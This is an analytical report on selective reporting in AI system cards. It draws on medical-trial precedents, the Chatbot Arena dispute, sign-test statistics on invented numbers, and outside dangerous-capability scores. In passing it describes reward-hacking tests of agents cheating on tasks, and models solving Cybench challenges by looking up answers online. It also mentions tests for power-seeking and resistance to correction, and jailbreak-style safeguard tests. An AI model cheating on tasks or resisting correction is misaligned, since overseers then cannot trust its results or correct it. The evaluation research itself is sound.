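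Today researchers must often register their outcomes publicly before a trial starts, but many still report different ones. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published in six weeks of late 2015 against its plan or registry entry from before the trial. Of the 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies, and the team sent the journal a letter about each of these. The trial researchers had correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and had added 365 new outcomes without declaring them. The journals published 23 of the 58 letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all of theirs, although all five journals had endorsed the reporting rules that the trials broke.

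Goldacre and colleagues followed two rules that work equally well for system cards. They counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the researchers declared the change, because there are often good reasons to make one. They also never commented on motives.

### No list of planned tests

Chan and colleagues could calculate their ratios because they knew the planned outcomes. No AI developer publicly registers a list of the tests it plans to run on a new model, so outsiders can't do the same with system cards.

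An earlier card is the closest thing to a plan. It shows that the developer was able to run the test, but not that it intended to run it again. Occasionally a company also publishes a plan for a particular test. Stein-Perlman found that Anthropic had once intended to give its models ten attempts at each AI-research task and count a single success as a pass, but later gave them only one attempt. A model that succeeds on 10% of its attempts has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of passing if it gets ten independent attempts, but only a 10% chance if it gets one. Outsiders know about the change only because Anthropic had published its original intention and its reasons.

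The ORBIT scale can still be adapted because it was made for cases without a plan. The last column of the table below gives the closest equivalent in a system card.

| ORBIT grade | What the trial report contains | Suspicion | Equivalent in a system card |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A statement that the result was not significant, without enough data | High | "No meaningful change", without a score |
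| B, C | A statement that the result was significant (B), or too little data to use (C) | Low | A score that appears only in a chart |
| D | A statement that the researchers analysed the outcome, without a result | High | A test named without a score |
| E, F | Clear signs that they measured it, but not that they analysed it | High (E) or low (F) | An adviser mentions tests that the developer hasn't published |
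| G | No mention, but they probably measured it | High | A test that the developer ran on its previous model |
| H | No mention, and they probably didn't measure it | Low | A test that the developer has never reported |
| I | Clear signs that they didn't measure it | None | A statement that the developer didn't run the test |

Most omitted tests would get a G or an H, the two grades that rest entirely on the reviewers' judgement. The asthma trials show how often even specialists can get that judgement wrong. A G is therefore little more than a reason to ask the company a question.

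STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, asks developers to state what result would have changed their conclusion and whether they registered this in advance. If developers also lodged a dated list of planned tests with an outside body before testing began, readers could compare the planned tests with the reported ones. Developers could keep the list confidential until release. Experience in medicine suggests that someone would also have to check the list against the card.

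### The Leaderboard Illusion

The best-documented case of selective disclosure in AI concerns general ability rather than danger. Users of the website Chatbot Arena enter a request and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The operator, LMArena, turns the votes into a score for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers privately tested many versions of a model there and published a score for only one. It counted 27 private versions tested between January and March 2025 by Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 by Google. Meta had 16 more on a separate leaderboard for images.

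Testing many versions helps because every score is partly luck. If a developer enters N versions and keeps the best, the published score is on average higher than a single honest attempt:

expected value of the highest of N scores > expected value of one score

If the luck in test scores follows a normal distribution, the best of 10 identical copies of a model will score, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations above the model's true level, and the best of 27 about 2.

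Singh and colleagues tried this on the site itself. They entered two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models ranked between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* answers that the scores of the identical copies lie within each other's margins of error, so the differences are only noise. This is true, but a developer who enters the same model repeatedly exploits that noise. LMArena's better argument is that voting continues after release, and fresh votes bring a lucky score back down. It estimates that the gain from repeated entries is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and shrinks to zero as more votes arrive.

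Singh and colleagues used a simulation to suggest a much larger gain, but they describe its results inconsistently. In one passage, testing 10 versions raises the best score by about 100 points, and in another, testing 20 versions raises it by about 50. Testing more versions can't produce a smaller gain under the same assumptions. LMArena also objects that Singh and colleagues chose the spread between versions arbitrarily. LMArena's smaller figure for the effect of luck is more believable.

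But the versions also differ in real quality, and LMArena sees nothing wrong with helping a developer find the one users like best. It adds that it publishes a score only for the model the developer releases. The blogger Simon Willison thinks this misses the main point. If a company can test dozens of versions and keep all the other scores private, it has an incentive to game the leaderboard, and the public can't see how good its models are overall.

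The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues call private testing an undisclosed privilege of a few large companies. LMArena says that the rules have been public since March 2024 and that any developer can enter as many versions as the system can handle. Singh and colleagues mostly work at Cohere, a competitor of those companies, and LMArena says Cohere itself tested nine unreleased models in early 2025. LMArena has since promised to state explicitly that private testing is allowed. If a developer has tested more than 10 versions in parallel, LMArena will also label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes have come in. Singh and colleagues had asked it to go further and publish every score permanently.

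Researchers could uncover this practice because an outside organisation ran the tests and the hidden versions appeared in public votes. A developer that runs a biology test on ten versions of a model internally leaves no such trace. To support a safety claim, the developer could also pick the version with the lowest score instead of the highest. McCaslin and colleagues cite the Arena case and warn that similar problems could arise in safety reporting, but they give no example of a company doing this with a dangerous-capability test.

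### A sign test on invented numbers

Suppose outsiders run the tests that a developer left out and want to judge whether the results look worse than chance would explain. The simplest method is a sign test, which counts the direction of each difference and ignores its size. All the numbers in this example are invented.

A developer has omitted eight public tests. Outsiders run all eight on its model and compare each result with the developer's reported result for the same ability. Seven of the eight are more alarming. If the developer had chosen its tests without regard to the results, each omitted result would be equally likely to be more or less alarming, like a coin toss. Eight tosses have 2^8 = 256 possible sequences. Exactly seven heads come up in 8 of them, and eight heads in 1, so

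chance of seven or more = (8 + 1) ÷ 256 = 3.5%

This 3.5% chance is below the 5% threshold researchers often use, but it applies only if the outsiders had predicted the direction in advance. If seven unusually weak results would have made them just as suspicious, they have to count both directions, which doubles the chance to 7.0%.

Developers drop tests that their models have mastered, so omitted tests tend to have higher scores than the harder ones that replaced them, even when no one is being dishonest. Outsiders checking for selective reporting should therefore exclude these saturated tests before they look at the results. They should also decide in advance how to judge which results are more alarming, for instance by the model's lead over human experts, because 60% on a hard test may be more worrying than 90% on an easy one.

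The biggest problem is that the eight results are not independent. A developer may drop several tests at once, such as when it replaces a whole set of AI-research tests. The scores also rise and fall together, because a model that is good at one kind of biology question is usually good at others.

If five of the eight tests belong to one set and always point in the same direction, while the other three are independent, there are only four coin tosses, with 16 possible sequences. Seven or more results are alarming only when the set of five is alarming and at least two of the other three tests are too, which happens in 4 of the 16 sequences, or 25% of the time. Seven alarming results out of eight would be fairly strong evidence if all the tests were independent, but here they are almost none. Even eight out of eight would happen by chance 1 time in 16, or 6.3% of the time.

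In reality the results would be partly related. Statisticians estimate how many independent results a related group is worth with

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where n is the number of results and r is the average correlation between them. With eight results and a correlation of 0.3, the effective number is 2.6.

Some evidence suggests that companies report out of habit rather than deciding afresh for each model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analysed the cards of the 500 most-downloaded models on the website Hugging Face. The texts clustered by developer, and the amount of safety vocabulary depended more on the developer than on the model's popularity, which explained less than 1% of the variation. The study counted words rather than test results and covered only models that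 anyone can download, so it is indirect evidence about the cards of leading commercial models.

Chan and colleagues dealt with the same problem by calculating a ratio for each trial and then combining the ratios. They had 50 usable trials for efficacy and 18 for harms. A study of system cards could treat each developer as one unit in the same way, but it would have only five. If each developer were equally likely to lean either way, the chance of all five leaning in the predicted direction would be 1 in 32, or 3.1%, so a single exception would leave the result inconclusive.

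### The critics and the companies

The main published criticisms are about how companies interpret and present their results, more than about missing tests. In his 2025 post, Stein-Perlman argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly didn't explain why their results showed that their models were safe. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, and OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help, without saying what kept them below the threshold. Anthropic put Claude Sonnet 4 below its biology threshold but published warning levels for many tests without making clear which ones mattered.

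If he is right, companies have less reason to hide a dangerous score than it might seem, because they can publish a result above the expert level and still declare the model below the threshold.

Stein-Perlman also argued that companies often fail to draw out their models' full ability. On part of RE-Bench, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from an older Claude Sonnet model, while METR had got 0.51 from the same model. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with a better set-up, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind corrected one of its own AI-research scores from about 0.15 to about 0.72 after recalculating it to allow for several attempts. A table of omissions would miss this problem, because a score that is far too low still counts as reported. Stein-Perlman calls his examples cherry-picked, since too little is public for a systematic study. They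 show that large underestimates happen, but not how often.

None of the three companies appears to have replied to the post. Anthropic's card had said that its RE-Bench scores were not directly comparable with METR's, but Stein-Perlman objects that it didn't explain why. One commenter on the post argued that very high warning levels may be reasonable, because current tests don't require a long memory or learning on the job, so a model can beat experts on them and still be of little use in a real project. The commenter admitted that this didn't explain why Anthropic had treated two similar models differently.

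Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Google changes which model it compares Gemini 4 Argon with, even in the summary of its safety report. According to his review on thezvi, the summary compares Argon with Gemini 3.1 Pro on producing forbidden content, but with Gemini 3.8 Flash on resisting malicious instructions hidden in other text. The switch could be innocent, because Argon had no single obvious predecessor. Flash was the newer model, but Pro belonged to Google's more powerful line.

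Even so, having two predecessors to choose from makes it easier to present Argon as an improvement. If only luck separated the three models' scores, Argon would beat a fixed predecessor on half of the tests. It would beat at least one of the two on two-thirds of them, because it would come last on only one-third. Google could remove the doubt by reporting both comparisons for every test.

Google does not appear to have answered this criticism either. In the report, it says it now publishes much more because capabilities are advancing quickly and managing the risks responsibly requires greater transparency. It also added assessments of how far AI has automated its own research, the risk of losing control of its models, and the models' tendencies to misbehave. Mowshowitz welcomes the greater length.

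He is more worried about a trend he sees at every leading company of running many tests and then making one overall judgement. He thinks this works if a company has a strong safety culture but fails completely if its leaders only want to look safe. The three leading developers have so far made decisions that seem reasonable to him, but none will commit to a fixed rule. Without one, a company can drop almost any test without breaking a promise, and outsiders can't tell whether the missing score would have changed the decision.

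## Outside scores for the tests developers left out

If a developer leaves a test out of its system card, someone else may still have published a result. Government institutes, nonprofits and universities run public tests on models they didn't build. These outside scores can show whether the missing score would have been alarming, embarrassing or ordinary.

### How the check works

1. Choose a public test that the developer omitted, altered or replaced with a private one.
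2. Find a score for the same model on the published form of the test, measured by someone else.
3. Compare it with the scores of competing models at the time, ideally from the same tester.

The outside score suggests a hidden danger if the model did much better than its competitors while its developer claimed it was below a capability threshold and published nothing equally alarming. It suggests a hidden weakness if the model did much worse than its competitors at something customers want. A score close to the competitors' suggests neither, and the developer more likely left the test out for a more ordinary reason, such as cost.

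The gap also has to be larger than luck would produce. If two models score p₁ and p₂ on a test with n questions, the 95% margin of error for the difference is

margin = 1.96 × √((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ n)

When two models score around 40%, the gap between them has to be about 21 points on Cybench's 40 hacking challenges to be statistically significant, but only about 8 points on the 322 questions of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). These thresholds are a little too strict when both models answer the same questions, as they usually do.

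### The matches

Outside scores are scattered across several sources. SecureBio publishes its own measurements, while TakeOverBench's *Benchmarks* collects scores from other sources. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* compares models on several biology tests. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has run Cybench. Meta, which develops Llama, published the Llama 4 scores below in its later *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), so they are not strictly outside scores.

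| Model and release | Test | In the model's card | Score found elsewhere | Nearest competitor | Suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3, April 2025 | VCT | Altered form | 43.8% (SecureBio) | 38%, Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most a weak sign of danger |
| OpenAI o4-mini, April 2025 | BioLP-bench | Omitted | Above human experts (*10 key insights*) | Unconfirmed | Neither |
| OpenAI GPT-5, August 2025 | SeqQA | Unconfirmed | 71.5% (*10 key insights*) | None higher in the same comparison | Neither |
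| OpenAI GPT-5, August 2025 | Cybench | Private substitute only | Unconfirmed, though CAISI ran all 40 challenges | 55%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Can't tell |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | VCT | Altered form | 38% (TakeOverBench) | 43.8%, o3 | Neither |
| Gemini 3 Pro, late 2025 | MLE-bench | Unconfirmed | 61%, with another company's agent (TakeOverBench) | Unconfirmed | Can't tell |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, early 2026 | VCT | Unconfirmed | Under 52.0%, but above every expert (SecureBio) | 48%, Claude Opus 4.5 | Neither |
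| Llama 4 Maverick, April 2025 | Cybench | Private substitute only | 17.5% (Meta) | 38%, Claude Opus 4 | Possible weakness |
| Llama 4 Maverick, April 2025 | VCT | Not yet available | 27.3%, text-only (Meta) | 28%, GPT-4.5 | Neither |
| Llama 4 Maverick, April 2025 | WMDP biology | Not reported | 86.4% (Meta) | 86.3%, gpt-oss-120b | Neither |

The best places to look for more matches are METR's time-horizon results, Epoch AI's collection of benchmark scores, and the official leaderboards for Cybench and CyberGym.

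### Virology scores for OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's o3 comes closest to being a case of hidden danger. OpenAI had placed the model below its High threshold for biology and had used an easier format of the VCT. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 scored 43.8% in the recommended format and beat 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* ran each test ten times per model and found that o3 did twice as well as the experts on the text-only questions.

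o3 also stood out from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but less clearly from Gemini 2.5 Pro. TakeOverBench lists 31% for Claude, which came out in February 2025, and 38% for Gemini. o3's 13-point lead over Claude is too large to be luck, but its 6-point lead over Gemini could be luck. Gemini 2.5 Pro was available from March, before o3 came out, but TakeOverBench gives its release date as July 17, so the 38% may belong to a later version.

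Even the larger lead would be weak evidence of concealment, because OpenAI published similarly alarming biology results in the same card.

Readers also lost little information when OpenAI left out BioLP-bench for o4-mini, because OpenAI's card included ProtocolQA, which measures almost the same skill. On BioLP-bench, o4-mini beat human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. GPT-5 scored 71.5% on SeqQA, the highest score in its comparison but below the human score of 79%.

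SecureBio found that Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose model card covers severe risks in a single page, was the first model to outscore every expert who had taken the VCT. But it can't have been far ahead of Claude Opus 4.5, which had already scored 48%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% in April 2026, the highest result SecureBio had measured up to then, so Gemini 3.1 Pro must have scored below that. SecureBio gives GPT-5.5's score as accurate to within 0.3 points, which presumably covers only the variation between repeated runs. With 322 questions, the margin of error is about 5 points.

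### Llama 4's scores, thirteen months late

The Future of Life Institute could find no public dangerous-capability test that Meta named when it released Llama 4 in April 2025. In May 2026, Meta published scores for one version, Llama 4 Maverick, in a report on Code World Model, a small programming model that anyone can download. Meta tested Maverick, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b alongside it as examples of models people could already download.

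| Test | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-Coder | gpt-oss-120b | Code World Model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 86.4% | 83.2% | 86.3% | 78.1% | Not given |
| WMDP chemistry | 76.5% | 65.9% | 73.3% | 64.6% | Not given |
| WMDP cyber | 70.5% | 69.0% | 61.4% | 63.6% | Not given |
| BioLP-bench | 15.9% | 12.5% | 25.0% | 17.7% | Not given |
| VCT, 101 text-only questions | 27.3% | 25.7% | 40.7% | 23.8% | 22.0% |
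| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 39.4% | 33.2% | 48.1% | 31.2% | 31.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 41.8% | 38.5% | 47.4% | 32.7% | 33.0% |
| Cybench, best of ten attempts | 17.5% | 25.0% | 27.5% | 25.0% | Not given |

The report supplies several results missing from the Llama 4 card. It also charts scores for three parts of LAB-Bench. None of its results concern AI research, so RE-Bench is still missing.

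Llama 4 Maverick had the highest score of the four models on every part of WMDP and the lowest on Cybench, where it solved 7 of 40 challenges. It was evidently better at answering questions about hacking than at hacking. But gpt-oss-120b solved only four more challenges, and with a total of 40, that difference could easily be luck.

Llama 4's biology scores were ordinary for spring 2025. On the VCT it scored far below o3 and close to GPT-4.5 (28%) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (31%), although those two probably took the full test with images. It beat the experts on the molecular biology test by more than the margin of error. An ordinary score matters more for Llama 4 than for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, because anyone can download Llama 4 and retrain it to stop refusing. Meta did not try such retraining for this report.

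Cybench is the omitted test most likely to have hidden a weakness. TakeOverBench lists a score of 38% for Claude Opus 4, which came out the month after Llama 4. Llama 4 Maverick solved fewer than half as many challenges, even with ten attempts at each. But Meta gave it only two basic tools and 15 minutes per attempt, and a less limited set-up might have raised its score. Meta says successful attempts usually finished well within the time limit.

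Meta had little reason to underrate Llama 4 here. It argued that Code World Model was safe to release if it was no more capable than models already available, so it benefited from high scores for Llama 4, whereas developers benefit from low scores in most safety reports. The argument is still uncomfortable, because Meta had released Llama 4 without publishing these scores and then used that model as part of the baseline to justify another release.

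The report is dated May 11, 2026, but Meta last accessed many of its references on September 18, 2025, so Meta may have had the scores for months by then. The codes in Llama 4's column are based only on documents published for that model's release, so the scores don't change them and are best placed in a note next to the cell.

Meta also discloses that it tested Code World Model for power-seeking and resistance to correction. It says it found nothing concerning but left out the results because it considered the research too immature to interpret. This omission would rate as highly suspicious on the ORBIT scale, but the tests measure behaviour rather than capability, so they don't affect the table of dangerous-capability tests.

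### Comparisons on the testers' own tests

Government institutes often test models on private tasks. These scores can't replace a missing public test result, but they come from one tester running competing models, a comparison that developers' cards often don't offer.

Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports results from the UK's AI Security Institute, which has 95 cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty. On the expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time, Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%. Opus 4.7 had a near-perfect score on Cybench, but it failed about half of these harder tasks and trailed Mythos Preview by 20 points.

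CAISI's comparison shows a similar result for OpenAI's model. In a table reposted in *Caisi states open models lag behind the American frontier*, GPT-5.5 scored 71% on a set of hacking challenges called CTF-Archive-Diamond, compared with 46% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 32% for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. This test could still measure GPT-5.5's hacking ability after the model had saturated OpenAI's own capture-the-flag set.

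Vals AI has scores for xAI's recent models on a cyber test, though it is unconfirmed whether it is one of the public tests discussed here. Grok 4.5 scored 71.0% and Grok 4.7 scored 69.5%, about level with Claude Fable 5.1 at 70.4% and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Max at 72.7%. But the much smaller Qwen 3.8 27B scored 67.8%, so the test may not separate strong models from weak ones well.

### What spoils a match

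Refusals are the most common problem when outsiders test a model through the public product. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test and scored very well on the rest. According to Meta, the test has 100 questions, so the score is based on answers to fewer than ten questions. With ten questions, a score of 65% has a margin of error of about 30 points.

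Refusals can also remove a model from the comparison. IQuestLab's *UBio ARCK*, which ranks models on biology tasks, leaves out Claude because Claude refused too many of the prompts, not because of selective reporting.

Some dashboards count refusals as successes. The Center for AI Safety runs frontier models on the same tests and ranks them by risk. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #66* explains that one part of its Risk Index uses the "refusal set" of the VCT to measure how useful a model is for answering dual-use biology questions. A lower score counts as safer whether the model doesn't know the answer or won't give it, so this score can't replace a missing VCT score.

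Testers can avoid most refusals if the safeguards are off. OpenAI's biological content filter was off when SecureBio tested GPT-5.5, and the model refused none of the VCT questions. CAISI compared the Chinese model Kimi K3 with American models on ExploitBench with the American models' system-level safeguards disabled. But only the developer can switch off safeguards on a model that runs on its own servers, so outside testers need the developer's cooperation to get the scores least affected by refusals.

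The tools available during a test can change a score as much as the model does. When CAISI ran Cybench with internet access, it found three instances of GPT-5 solving a challenge by looking up the answer online, and one of o3 doing so. If GPT-5's three instances had been on different challenges in a single run, they would have added 7.5 points to its score. CAISI ran some models several times, so the effect was probably smaller.

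Gemini 3 Pro's 61% on MLE-bench has a similar problem. The company Fractal AI Research got that score with its own agent, PiEvolve, so the result partly measures Fractal's software. Opening instructions also affect scores. When Meta tried six versions of them on Code World Model, the model's VCT score ranged from 20.2% to 24.0%.

One model name can cover several versions. SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5, and the one OpenAI released may have behaved differently. Developers also change safeguards after release. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that scores on a test of refusals changed from one day to the next.

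An evaluator with early access may need the developer's permission to publish. If so, the developer can suppress an unwelcome outside score just as it can leave one out of its own system card, and the published outside scores are no longer an independent check. An evaluator may also choose to withhold model names. Ho and Berg (2025), in Epoch AI's review of biology tests, noted that some outside evaluators had not named the models they tested. The UK AISI still uses labels such as "Model B" in some of its safeguards results, so nobody can match those results to a system card.

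Collections of scores also go out of date. In April 2026, TakeOverBench still listed Claude Opus 4.5's 48% as the highest VCT score, although SecureBio measured 52.0% for GPT-5.5 that month. TakeOverBench's top scores for chemistry and self-copying were 13 months old. LLM Stats' *Virology Capabilities Test* listed only one model in June 2026, with an unverified score.

SecureBio's own dashboard is a better source for biology. SecureBio says the dashboard contains all its model scores, covering nine companies and more than three years, and that it runs each test with identical settings. Identical settings remove many of the differences in set-up, but refusals can still affect the scores.

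### Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, says it runs its tests on each new release and publishes every result. In early December 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* had 78 model reports and 17 tests. The company keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents anyone else from repeating the tests.

The tests the company features measure safeguards and behaviour, although it describes its work as testing for "harmful capabilities". In Chemical Misuse Safeguards and Biological Misuse Safeguards, attackers try to trick the model into helping with weapons, and the score is the chance that one attempt succeeds. Reward Hacking measures how often a model working as an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. A lower score is better on all three.

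| Model | Chemical Misuse Safeguards | Biological Misuse Safeguards | Reward Hacking | Results in the model's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% | 16 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% | 9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% | 8 |

A model can score low on the biology test because it knows little biology or because its safeguards are strong. GPT-6.2 Astra complied in only 2.9% of attempts, but that doesn't show how much biology it knows. Scale Labs draws the same distinction when it describes its own test, FORTRESS. The VCT and WMDP measure what a model can do with dangerous knowledge, while FORTRESS measures how well the model's safeguards resist attackers.

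Gray Swan's featured scores therefore can't fill the gaps in the capability tables. They can help readers check a developer's claim that its safeguards are strong enough for a model it considers dangerous.

Publishing every result also doesn't mean running every test on every model. The report on GPT-6.2 Astra has 16 results, the one on Gemini 4 Neon has eight, and Gray Swan has Reward Hacking scores for only 20 models. A gap in the tracker may just mean that Gray Swan hasn't run the test yet.

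Gray Swan also sells its services to the companies it ranks. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers frontier developers findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card". The company has an independence policy but still has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with its customers.
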